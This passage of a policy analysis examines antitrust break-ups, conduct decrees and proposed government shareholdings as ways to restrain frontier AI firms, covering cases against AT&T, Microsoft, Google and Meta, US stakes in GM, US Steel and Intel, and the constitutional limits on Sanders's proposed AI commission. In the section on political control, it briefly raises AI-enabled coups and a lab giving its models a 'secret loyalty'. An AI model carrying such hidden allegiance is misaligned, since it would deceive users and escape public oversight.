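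Courts still had to supervise the companies after AT&T's break-up. The decree barred the regional companies from long-distance service and manufacturing, so a federal judge, Harold Greene, spent years deciding which new activities to permit. Congress replaced the decree in 1996. By the end of 2006, one company had bought AT&T and owned four of the seven regional groups. The separation lasted long enough for competitors to establish themselves, but keeping the companies apart for longer would have required a law or a strict merger policy.

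### Microsoft's reprieve

The government sued Microsoft in 1998 for protecting its Windows monopoly, mainly by obstructing the Netscape web browser. Two years later the trial judge ordered the company to split into an operating-system business and an applications business. His order also limited common ownership by letting executives with large holdings, such as Bill Gates, own shares in only one of the two companies.

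In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, agreed that Microsoft had broken the law but overturned the break-up. The trial judge had held no hearing on the remedy and had given interviews about the case while it was in progress. The appeals court also wanted clearer proof, before a break-up, that Microsoft's illegal conduct had caused its dominance. It added that Microsoft had grown mainly from within, so there was no obvious way to divide it, unlike a company formed by mergers.

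Microsoft's antitrust settlement, approved in 2002, imposed conduct rules instead of a break-up. The company could not retaliate against computer makers for promoting rival software, and it had to give other companies the technical information their programs needed to work with Windows. Microsoft took so long to produce usable documents that the court extended parts of the decree. When the decree expired in 2011, Windows still ran on about nine in ten personal computers.

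Judging the decree by that figure alone would be too harsh, because competition came from websites and phones that did not need Windows. Supporters think the rules and the memory of the trial stopped Microsoft from using Windows to block Google, while sceptics think Google would have succeeded anyway. Nobody can know what would have happened without the decree, so the case does not clearly show whether conduct rules work.

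For AI companies, the appeals court's distinction between internal growth and mergers may matter more. OpenAI and Anthropic grew mostly from within. SpaceX and xAI were separate companies until recently, so they would be easier to split up, though a court would still need a legal reason to do it.

### What merger remedies show

Famous monopoly cases are too few to analyze statistically. Antitrust agencies have much more experience with mergers, which they often allow on condition that the companies sell some assets or follow certain rules.

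*The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012* (2017), a report by FTC staff, reviewed 89 of the agency's own orders. For 50 of them, the staff interviewed buyers of the divested assets, competitors and others, and collected sales data. The staff counted a remedy as a success if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or soon returned to it. Every sale of a complete, continuing business succeeded. When companies sold only selected assets, such as a few factories or product lines, about 70% of the remedies succeeded. The orders for four vertical mergers, which join companies at different levels of an industry, relied largely on conduct rules, and all succeeded.

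The FTC was evaluating its own remedies, and it relied on interviews, which are weaker evidence than prices. It had also chosen conduct rules mainly for deals that seemed to suit them, so their perfect record does not mean they would have worked in other deals. The difference in success rates between selling complete businesses and selling selected assets is more informative, because the FTC used both remedies on mergers between competitors. It suggests that splitting an AI lab would be riskier than spinning off Amazon's cloud division, which is close to a complete business, because half of a lab's researchers and chips is a selection of assets.

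In *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015), John Kwoka gathered published studies of what happened to prices after particular mergers and sorted them by what the agencies had done. On average, prices rose even when an agency had imposed a remedy, and they rose more after conduct remedies than after divestitures. Michael Vita and David Osinski, economists at the FTC, objected in a 2016 review that his sample was small and unrepresentative. Only a few of the mergers had conduct remedies, so the comparison with divestitures is suggestive at best. His evidence that divestitures often fail to protect customers should also worry supporters of break-ups.

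Whether a break-up works better than a conduct decree depends a good deal on how the firm could evade the decree. An order to license patents for free is easy to check because the company either grants the licence or does not. The AT&T cases favour a break-up where cheating is harder to detect, as it would be at a cloud company that serves both its own lab and a competitor's.

### Google and Meta

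American courts have recently been unwilling to break up technology companies. The Justice Department and the FTC have lost their three most recent attempts, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, and still have monopoly trials ahead against Amazon and Apple.

#### Google search

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly by paying companies to make its search engine the exclusive default on phones and browsers. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022 (Vaheesan 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser at once, and its Android operating system later if other measures failed.

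Mehta refused both in September 2025. He said the government had "overreached", because Google had not used either product to impose its illegal restrictions (Fortune, 2025). According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard, his test required the government to show that Chrome had a significant causal connection to Google's continued monopoly and that a sale was necessary to repair the harm. He found that it had shown neither.

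A federal court imposed conduct rules on Google instead of ordering a break-up. The rules last six years and ban exclusive contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Google must also share some search data with competitors, but it is still allowed to pay to be the default search engine.

Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case", because chatbots had begun to threaten ordinary search engines and investors were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. That made a drastic remedy seem less necessary. He also worried that Google would use its power in search to dominate AI, so he extended some of the rules to its generative AI products, including Gemini, as Digiday reports. Google is therefore a frontier AI firm already under a conduct decree, although the decree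 governs how it distributes its products and not how it trains or tests its models.

Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, thinks that events have proved Mehta wrong about AI and that Google's position in search has strengthened. Alphabet's market value rose by $1.3 trillion, or 45%, in the year after the decision, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). But much of that rise probably reflects enthusiasm for Google's AI, so it is a poor measure of how weak the remedy was.

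#### Google advertising

The other Google case concerns the software that sells advertising space on websites. Publishers manage their space with a Google product called DFP, and advertisers bid for it on Google's exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally required publishers to use DFP to get full access to AdX. The government asked her to make Google sell AdX, publish the code that runs DFP's auctions and, if necessary, sell the rest of DFP.

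On 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected every structural proposal. In her opinion, unsealed two weeks later, she called divestiture "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Montoya lists her main reasons: a sale would be complicated, the government had no committed buyer, and courts do not normally order divestiture when a company has illegally tied one product to another. Brinkema also thought AI might transform the industry before Google could finish separating its businesses.

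Her order requires AdX and DFP to work with rival products on equal terms and bars Google's main buying tool for advertisers from favouring the company's own exchange. A monitor will check compliance for six years; the government had asked for 15. The Department of Justice (2026) called this a "significant victory" and noted that Google had offered further concessions during and after the hearings. The threat of a break-up may have helped to produce those concessions, and if so it was useful even though the judge refused to order one.

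The lawyers disagreed mainly over whether anyone could detect cheating. The government warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect". Google replied that the government's own chief economist had accepted that well-designed conduct rules would make divestiture unnecessary if somebody enforced them. Enforcing them would be hard. According to Montoya, Google had repeatedly dropped a policy publishers disliked and then found another way to favour itself.

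In its slides for the court, the Department of Justice also argued that judges' lack of business expertise is a reason to prefer a clean separation, because it leaves a judge less to supervise. Judges often avoid break-ups because of that same lack of expertise. The search case offers some support for the government's argument, because Google and the government are already arguing over what Mehta's order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the enforcers want measures beyond what the court imagined. But the judge in the AT&T case was also busy for years after that company's break-up.

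Conduct rules had the advantage of speed. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* estimated that an appeal could take 18 to 30 months and would delay any sale until well into 2028, whereas Google could start following conduct rules during the appeal. Speed would matter even more in a case about AI models.

#### Meta

The FTC sued Meta (then called Facebook) in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Both had been separate companies, so they were more natural candidates for a sale than Chrome. But the case never reached the stage of ordering a sale, because Judge James Boasberg ruled on 18 November 2025 that the FTC had not proved Meta was a monopoly.

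The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family. Boasberg found that Meta's apps had changed since the suit began and now mostly showed videos from strangers. Posts from friends took up only 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram. He therefore considered TikTok and YouTube close competitors. The FTC had to prove that Meta had monopoly power at the time of the ruling, not only when it bought the two companies, and five years of change had made this much harder.

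#### The appeals

The FTC appealed the Meta decision in January 2026. In the search case, the Justice Department and a group of states filed notices of appeal in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Google is challenging the duty to share data and the rules for its AI products, as well as the finding that it broke the law.

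The government no longer seems to be pursuing the sale of Chrome. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) concentrates on a ban on Google's payments for default placement. The government argues that Judge Mehta failed to follow the du Pont decision of 1961, under which a remedy must above all restore competition. The states add that without a ban, Google can use profits from its past misconduct to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, has still asked the court to order the Chrome sale, according to MediaPost's *Google Should Be Forced To Shed Chrome, Advocacy Group Argues* (2026).

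Google and the Justice Department jointly asked the DC Circuit to hear the search appeal as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In the advertising case, Google has appealed against the government's win, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. The Justice Department did not rule out appealing against Brinkema's refusal to order a break-up, though it welcomed the rest of her decision.

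If the D.C. Circuit accepts the government's reading of du Pont, judges will find it harder to reject a strong remedy on the grounds that it would hurt the company or its partners. Vaheesan, of the Open Markets Institute, thinks the Supreme Court settled this long ago when it called divestiture the "most effective" antitrust remedy. But du Pont had bought the shares it had to sell. In its brief in the advertising case, the Department of Justice (2025) likewise drew on decisions about companies that had unlawfully acquired a monopoly. Those decisions are a less certain guide for a company that built its dominant product itself, as the Microsoft ruling shows.

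### What antitrust law cannot reach

American antitrust law allows a company to be large, or even a monopoly. Under the Sherman Act of 1890, the government must prove that a company has monopoly power in a defined market and gained or kept it by excluding competitors, not merely by having a better product. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, the government can challenge a merger or share purchase that may substantially reduce competition. In either kind of case, it must then justify the remedy. Recent decisions require strong evidence that milder measures would fail before a monopolist can be broken up.

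Most frontier AI firms would not meet even the first requirement, monopoly power. In the 1945 Alcoa decision, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly too little. The largest model developer had only 19% of use on OpenRouter in July 2026. A court might define a narrower market for the most capable models, but leading that market by having better models would not be illegal. Nvidia, with about 86% of AI processors, is much closer to the threshold, though the government would still have to prove that it had excluded competitors unlawfully.

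The Clayton Act is a more promising way to challenge links between companies. It could apply to cloud companies' shares in AI labs, or to a merger between two labs, without proof that either company was a monopoly. It would not help against the founder of an independent lab who had made no acquisitions.

Delay is another weakness. The cases that ended in a remedy took 3.5 to 13 years, not counting any appeals still to come. If a lab releases a new generation of models every six months, even the fastest case would have spanned seven generations. A suit filed when one lab had a dangerous lead might end after the lead had disappeared, as the FTC's case against Meta ended after TikTok had grown. If the lead had instead become permanent, the remedy might come too late to matter.

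Political power is even further from what courts consider. Senator John Sherman, the 1890 Act's namesake, compared monopolists to kings, and Hand thought Congress might have wanted many small producers for social and moral reasons as well as economic ones. Since the 1970s, however, judges have mostly asked whether a company's conduct raises prices or reduces output, quality or innovation. A founder who controls a lab's votes, spends heavily on elections and supplies models to the army has not harmed competition by doing so. A lab that gave its models a secret loyalty would break other laws, but probably not the Sherman Act.

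An antitrust case can reduce political power as a by-product, for example by taking away the monopoly profits that pay for lobbying. It can also leave the main owner richer, as the Standard Oil dissolution did. Congress has more freedom than the courts, and in the 1935 utility break-ups it restructured a whole industry without proof that each company had abused its position.

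## Whether a government shareholder would restrain the firms

Congress could make the government the largest shareholder in every frontier AI firm, but it could not control how later governments used the shares. Senator Bernie Sanders's office expects his proposed commission to block decisions that hurt Americans. Critics expect the government to protect the companies because it would profit from them, or to use the companies for its own ends. Which of these happens would depend on what the people voting the shares wanted and who could dismiss them.

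### Profiting from the companies it regulates

Nat Purser of the consumer group Public Knowledge warned against any arrangement that makes officials less willing to enforce safety rules because enforcement would lower the value of the government's shares (The Next Web, *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI*). If a new rule cut OpenAI's $852 billion value by a tenth, a public fund with 5% of the company would lose about $4.3 billion, and one with 50% would lose $42.6 billion.

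The government already has a financial interest in the firms' profits, because it takes 21% of them in tax. If it also owned 5% of a company, its claim on each extra dollar of taxable profit would rise from 21 cents to about 25. A small stake would therefore add little to the existing conflict of interest, while the 50% stake Sanders proposes would nearly triple the government's claim, to about 60 cents. But shares are more tempting than tax because they have a price every day, and a president can take credit when it rises. Axios reported that Trump cited the government's stake in the chip maker Intel when he said he "should be a stockbroker".

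The government could also help AI companies through rules that aren't about AI. Latitude Media notes that the companies' growth depends on electricity. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission was considering how quickly large data centres could connect to the grid and how much they should pay for upgrades. A government that owned shares in AI companies, even non-voting ones, would gain from fast connections and low charges, and other electricity customers might have to pay the rest of the upgrade costs.

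If the government owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, it would profit whenever a customer switched to OpenAI. Huddleston and DeHaven worry that officials who buy software would prefer a supplier the government partly owned. Equal stakes in all the large companies, as in Sanders's bill, would remove the reason to favour one over another. But the fund would still lose money when customers moved to a small start-up or a free Chinese model, so the government would have a reason to protect the large companies as a group.

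### Political control of the models

David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", has cautioned against government stakes in AI companies. Axios attributes this mainly to his libertarian views and his concern about what a stake could mean with Democrats in power. Democrats could have the same concern about a stake under Trump. Sanders replies that private control is already unaccountable. According to Roll Call, he told reporters that the commission's decisions would be "accountable to the public, which we do not have right now".

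Voters cannot remove Mark Zuckerberg from Meta, but they can remove a president only at an election, and a president who controlled the leading models might be able to make that election less fair.

People who worry about AI-enabled coups may see a merger of state and lab as the worst case, because a president who commands the army would no longer need anyone else's permission to use the models. While state and lab are separate, a president who wants a model without the usual restrictions has to ask for it, and someone at the lab can refuse. When the Pentagon demanded changes to Anthropic's product, the company refused, and the dispute went to court. Huddleston and DeHaven ask what would have happened if the government had also been a large shareholder. With enough votes, it could have replaced the directors, who could have replaced the chief executive, and the public might never have learned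 that anyone had objected.

Even a tiny stake can bring political influence if it comes with special rights. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed company bought 1% of a major subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The buyer received one of the subsidiary's three board seats and gave it to an official from China's internet regulator. Huddleston and DeHaven fear that a US government stake in an AI firm could similarly give officials influence over what AI models tell people, or access to users' data.

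Governments can pressure companies without owning shares, as the Pentagon did. Ownership adds the danger that officials can replace the people who resist. That danger is small if the government has 5% of a company and no special rights, and large if it has half the votes.

### What Washington has done with its stakes

#### General Motors

The US government put about $50 billion into General Motors (GM) and owned 61% of it when GM left bankruptcy in July 2009. Officials had forced out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, in March, when the government was only a lender. As a shareholder, the Treasury chose most of the first board but promised to vote only on major matters, such as the election of directors, and to leave daily business to the managers. It also limited executives' pay under the rules of the rescue programme.

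The Treasury mostly kept its promise, but members of Congress were less restrained. Representative Barney Frank persuaded GM to delay closing a parts warehouse in his Massachusetts district. Congress also gave a right to arbitration to dealers that GM wanted to drop, and the company took hundreds of them back.

The government's clearest favour to GM was a tax break. A company that changes owners normally loses much of its right to set old losses against future profits, but the Treasury exempted companies it had rescued. This let GM keep about $45 billion of past losses, as Mark Ramseyer and Eric Rasmusen describe in *Can the Treasury Exempt Its Own Companies from Tax?* (2011). At the 35% tax rate of the time, those losses could have saved GM up to $16 billion. Ford, which had not needed a rescue, had to adopt a plan to discourage large share purchases that might have made it lose the same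 right.

There is less evidence that the government was lenient with GM over safety. In 2010 the transport secretary told owners of recalled Toyotas to stop driving them. He quickly withdrew the remark, and some people suspected him of helping GM. But Toyota's cars did have defects, and the company later admitted misleading customers about them. In the same year, the road safety agency decided not to investigate GM's faulty ignition switches, which GM later linked to 124 deaths. The agency had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any GM shares, so ownership is at most part of the explanation.

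The government sold its last shares in 2013 and lost roughly $10 billion on the rescue, according to Fortune (2025). Officials had always planned to sell, so they had little reason to build up their influence. A permanent AI fund would have no planned exit to limit its influence in this way.

#### US Steel

A golden share is a single share that gives its holder, usually a government, a veto over listed decisions. The Irish Times' *Intel shares jump on possible US government investment* (2025) mentions the one the Trump administration took in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. That share pays no dividends, but it lets the president appoint a director and stop the company from moving its headquarters, cutting promised investment, sending production abroad or closing certain plants. The company's charter gives these powers to Trump by name while he is in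 office, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards.

In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Granite City, Illinois, while still paying the roughly 800 workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the government's golden share to block the plan, and the company dropped it.

The US Steel golden share is the best evidence that a government shareholder can restrain a company quickly. A similar share in an AI lab could cover decisions such as releasing a model that had failed a safety test. Because the share would pay nothing, it would give the government no reason to protect the lab's profits. But the US Steel share depends on the judgment of one politician, who used it to save a plant in one town. A president who held such a share in a lab could decline to block a dangerous release, or could demand a favour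 in return for approving a safe one.

#### Intel

In August 2025 Trump called Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, "highly conflicted" because of Tan's investments in Chinese technology companies. Trump later praised Tan's "amazing story", and the government soon announced that it was taking about 10% of Intel, according to Semafor. The government received 433.3 million shares at an average of $20.47 each, in return for $8.9 billion in federal funding that it had already awarded Intel.

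In *'Rejection will have consequences'*, Stan (2026) describes court documents showing how hard the Commerce Department pushed for the government's 10% stake in Intel. The documents come from a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, against the company's board and the department, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). A judge will hear the case on 10 December.

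Intel described the government's stake as passive, with no board seat and no special right to information. The shares have votes, but according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a disclosure to investors, the Commerce Department must normally vote for the board's candidates and proposals. It may vote freely on proposals that would break its agreement with Intel or harm Intel's relationship with the government.

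This arrangement protects Intel's managers. If every shareholder votes and the government votes its 9.9% with the board, opponents need about 55.5% of the other shareholders' votes to reach 50% of the total. Intel warned investors that the government's stake would reduce their influence and might discourage other companies from making deals with Intel. It also warned that foreign governments might impose extra rules on the company, which made 76% of its 2024 sales outside the United States.

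The government has a stronger influence over whether Intel keeps control of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. If Intel's ownership of the business falls below 51%, the government can buy up to 240.5 million more Intel shares at $20 each. At the early November share price of about $55, that would be worth around $8.5 billion to the government, at the expense of other shareholders. A similar contract could penalise an AI lab for breaking a safety commitment without giving officials any say over its other decisions.

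The administration also encouraged Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX to work with Intel, according to eWeek's *White House Encouraged Apple to Use Intel Foundry*. That looks like favouritism, but the government might have done the same without owning any shares, because it wants more chips made in America for security reasons.

The government's Intel stake has made money, but its value is volatile. It was worth about $61 billion in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026). The administration has gone on to take stakes in more than 20 companies, by Huddleston and DeHaven's count. *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome, 2026) criticises this portfolio as risky, and *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (Fortune, 2026) reports that market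 strategists expect more scrutiny from Washington and the courts.

Officials got the most from both GM and Intel before the government owned any shares in them, by using their power over money the companies needed. At Intel, the government also promised not to use most of the votes that came with its shares.

### Studies of state ownership

Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman's *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (2006) tested whether governments regulate their own companies more gently. It covered 15 European Union countries between 1997 and 2003, when new telephone companies had to pay the former monopoly a regulated charge to use its network. Where the state owned more of the former monopoly, these charges tended to be higher, which protected it from competitors. The effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent of the government.

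A government that owns part of a cloud company and regulates what the company's rivals pay for computing power is in a similar situation. Konisky and Teodoro found that regulators were less likely to punish publicly owned power plants, which also suggests that public ownership may weaken enforcement.

In *The Effects of Government Ownership on Bank Lending* (2004), Paola Sapienza found direct political influence on lending in Italy. State-owned banks charged less than private banks for loans to similar companies, and the discount was larger in areas where the political party linked to the bank was stronger. AI companies could favour a party's supporters in less visible ways, for example by giving them earlier access to a new model.

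Results for partly state-owned companies are mixed. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) found that share prices rose less when a sovereign wealth fund bought into a company than when a comparable private investor did. The gap was larger when the fund took a board seat, and the companies became less profitable over the next three years. However, *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder* (Inoue, Lazzarini and Musacchio, 2013) found that stakes held by Brazil's development bank improved companies' returns, especially when the country's financial markets were less developed. Frontier AI firms can already raise enormous amounts of private money, so they have less to gain from state funding.

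Studies of profit also can't settle whether a public owner would restrain a company. If the government made an AI lab delay a dangerous model, the lab would earn less, which would count as a failure in such a study. The telephone and bank studies are more useful because they measure how governments behave when they own a company.

### The timing of OpenAI's offer

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* notes that news of the offer came six days after OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lutnick had reportedly warned Sam Altman not to release the model without approval. Altman had also discussed the stake with Lutnick and other officials, and Lutnick's department had negotiated the government's stake in Intel. Lutnick could therefore influence both when OpenAI released a product and whether the government would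 profit from it.

That doesn't show that OpenAI offered shares in return for approval, and Anthropic's experience is evidence against such a trade. American export controls forced Anthropic to disable two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for most of June. It restored access at the start of July, although it had reportedly not discussed giving the government a stake.

The greater risk is that a completed deal would influence the government's later decisions. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, delaying the next model would cost the public fund money too, and other labs might suspect they needed to offer shares to get equal treatment. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that companies could use public ownership to "purchase political indulgence". For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, giving up 5% of its stock might cost less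 than strict regulation or a break-up.

### Safeguards

Most safeguards against political control also make it harder for the public to restrain a founder.

| Arrangement | Would the government profit from lenient rules? | Could a president direct the company? | Could the public restrain the founder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Yes | Not through the shares | No |
| Citizens' individual accounts | Indirectly, because voters would profit | Only by influencing the accounts' managers | Hardly |
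| Small fund at arm's length | Yes | With difficulty | Rarely |
| Commission with half the votes | Yes | Yes, if the president can dismiss its members | Yes |
| Golden share | No | On listed decisions, if the president holds it | On listed decisions |

#### Non-voting shares

Kalash wants any public stake to be largely passive. A separate fund would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended, and general laws would govern safety and liability. He would also rule out special treatment in government contracts and automatic rescues for failing companies. Sanders's bill would also bar its fund from rescuing an insolvent AI company, but Congress could still rescue one with other money.

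Giving the government non-voting shares would remove a tool that a president could misuse, but the founder would stay in charge and the government would still have a reason to want higher profits.

#### Individual accounts

If citizens owned AI shares through personal accounts, someone else would probably vote on their behalf, because few people with $1,000 of stock study a company's proposals. In the early 1990s, Czechoslovakia gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. In the first round, Czech investors placed about 70% of their vouchers with investment funds. Banks in which the state still had large holdings ran many of the biggest funds, so the government kept considerable influence over the companies it had given away.

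Accounts would also give millions of voters a reason to oppose rules that lowered AI share prices. Politicians might then be lenient towards AI companies even if the government itself owned no shares in them.

#### A fund at arm's length

Norway's fund is the usual model, but it avoids the conflict between owning companies and regulating them partly by investing only abroad, so it owns no companies that depend mainly on the Norwegian government's rules. An American AI fund could not do the same. Norway's fund also normally limits itself to 10% of a company's voting shares. An independent public investor with a small stake can object to a founder's plans, but it will usually lose. In November 2025, the fund voted against a Tesla pay award for Elon Musk that could be worth about $1 trillion, but more than three-quarters of the votes cast supported it.

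The US retirement fund for federal employees owns a great deal of American stock. The law forbids government agencies and officials from voting these shares, so private investment managers vote them instead. The same rule for an AI fund would keep politicians away from the votes, but it would give more power to large investment firms, whose clients mostly want higher returns.

#### An independent commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

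Sanders's commission would have enough votes to restrain a founder, so its independence from the president matters more than its voting power. His Senate bill would let the president dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after he introduced it, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not use those same words to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal.

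Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025 because he considered their service inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officials who use it. They overruled a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from such dismissals.

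The ruling does not automatically cover Sanders's commission. The court said some offices created by Congress have no executive power, and it declined to define exactly what that power includes. Unlike the FTC, the commission would not write binding rules, decide cases against companies or sue them. Its defenders could argue that it only manages investments and votes shares, as a pension fund does.

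That argument would probably fail. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the court's view that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out an instruction from Congress "against private parties". The commission would have to use its votes to promote worker welfare and public safety, even if a company's other shareholders objected. It would also be part of the Treasury and have to consult the labour secretary.

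On the same day, in a separate 5–4 decision, the court upheld similar protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). But the court relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the country's first national banks. A commission for AI shares has no comparable history. The nearest early example in the *Slaughter* opinion may be the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which bought back government debt. The court found that the president could remove its members from that work.

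If a court struck down only the protection from dismissal, the rest of the commission could survive. A president could then dismiss commissioners for how they voted, and the others would know it. The commission, which Sanders designed to make AI companies accountable, would still hold half the votes at every large one. Published voting records would reveal some abuses, but the bill lets the commission omit a company's confidential information from its reports on what happens in boardrooms.

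The president could not fill vacancies alone, because new commissioners would still have to come from congressional leaders' lists and win Senate approval. Congress could also require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission can act, as the Congressional Research Service suggests, but Sanders's bill includes neither rule. If decisions needed five of the seven votes, the four members allowed to one party could not act alone.

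A president could still paralyse such a commission by dismissing three members. In the worked example of a founder with ten-vote shares, the public fund would hold half of all votes and the founder 31%. If the fund did not vote, the founder would have 62% of the votes cast, the same as before the bill. People who fear a president more than a founder might accept that outcome, but it would defeat the purpose of taking the shares.

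The ruling also weakens the separation between owner and regulator that Kalash recommends. In the European telephone study, independent regulators reduced governments' favouritism towards their own companies. An American president can now dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and so could direct the FTC as well as decide how the government uses its shares.

Congress could instead give the votes to shareholders outside the federal executive, such as state pension funds or the court-approved trustees of a compulsory voting trust. Calling the new body a private corporation would probably not be enough to place it outside the government. The law that founded Amtrak, the passenger railway, said it was not part of the government, but in 1995 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government for constitutional purposes because Congress had created it to serve public goals and the president appointed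 most of its directors.

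## Whether compulsory ownership changes are lawful and workable

A commission or trustee can vote shares in an AI company only after the shares have been lawfully transferred to it. Senator Sanders's bill would transfer them through a tax, which avoids paying the owners but invites constitutional challenges. No court has ruled on a federal tax that a company can pay only in its own stock, so both sides rely on earlier cases about raisins, oyster shells and foreign profits.

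### A taking or a tax

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), law professor Ilya Somin argues that Sanders' plan to take half of AI firms' shares plainly breaks this rule, because shares are property and taking half of them is still a taking. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court treated even a cable box on a landlord's roof as a taking. He also argues that calling the transfer a tax would not make it lawful, because the government could then seize a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights.

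If Somin is right, the government would owe shareholders the market value of what it took. Sanders estimates that value at $7 trillion, about as much as the federal government spends in a year.

The raisin case may support Somin's argument more than the cable box case does. To keep prices up, the Department of Agriculture made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47% of it in one year. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, and that the government could not demand the raisins as a condition of letting growers sell the rest across state lines, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). An AI company could similarly argue that Congress cannot demand half its shares as a condition of staying in business.

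Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose proposal Sanders adopted, respond in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* by citing a 1929 Supreme Court case. The court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. Maryland could have charged oyster packers the same amount in money, so the court saw no objection to payment in kind. But in the raisin ruling, the court distinguished the oyster case on the ground that wild oysters belonged to the state in the first place. The findings in the U.S. Senate bill describe AI as "a public resource", which might make the oyster case seem more applicable, but Congress cannot make Anthropic's shares public property just by declaring that they are.

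A better reply is that the tax takes no existing shares. The company issues new ones, and shareholders keep those they have. Governments often reduce the value of shares without paying compensation, for instance by raising corporate taxes. A court might still consider the result, since an owner of 10% of the company now has only 5% of the profits and votes.

The government's voting rights are the hardest part of the bill to defend. A cash tax gives the government money but no control, so the oyster argument supports a claim on profits much better than it supports taking half the shareholder votes. Congress could make the bill easier to defend by letting companies pay in cash or by taking a smaller block of non-voting shares, but either change would make the bill less able to restrain founders.

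Remedies that leave owners with their money are legally safer. In 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. A federal appeals court rejected the company's takings claim, partly because the company could sell the business. Owners also kept the value of their holdings in the utility break-ups that the Supreme Court upheld in 1946. Under a compulsory voting trust, a founder would keep their dividends but could still claim that votes worth billions had gone to somebody else.

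Conduct rules can face the same objection. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, warns that forcing companies to reveal trade secrets to the public could be unconstitutional. A rule that made companies give the same information to a regulator in confidence would be easier to defend.

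#### Avi-Yonah's view

In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, the tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah raises no takings objection to Sanders's bill. He compares it with a proposal by the economist Dean Baker to replace the corporate tax with government shares. The government is already in effect a 21% partner, because it taxes profits and lets companies deduct past losses. The comparison makes Sanders's bill look better than it is, because companies would owe the shares in addition to the tax.

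Avi-Yonah thinks the main benefit of public shares is regulatory control, which Somin treats as evidence of a taking. Avi-Yonah would go further than Bearer-Friend and Polcz by giving the government a golden share, as Britain did in some privatised utilities. If the share paid no dividends, the government would take much less value from investors, and any compensation might be small. He also warns that voters may blame a government shareholder for harm it failed to stop, which could make politicians reluctant to adopt the idea.

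### A tax on property or on an activity

Even a valid tax has to follow the Constitution's rules on how Congress may collect it. As the Supreme Court explained in *Moore v. United States* (2024), Congress must apportion direct taxes, which fall on people or property, among the states by population. Indirect taxes, which fall on activities or transactions, need only apply uniformly nationwide. If Sanders's $7 trillion levy were a direct tax, West Virginia, which has about 0.5% of Americans and no frontier AI firm, would have to supply about $35 billion of it.

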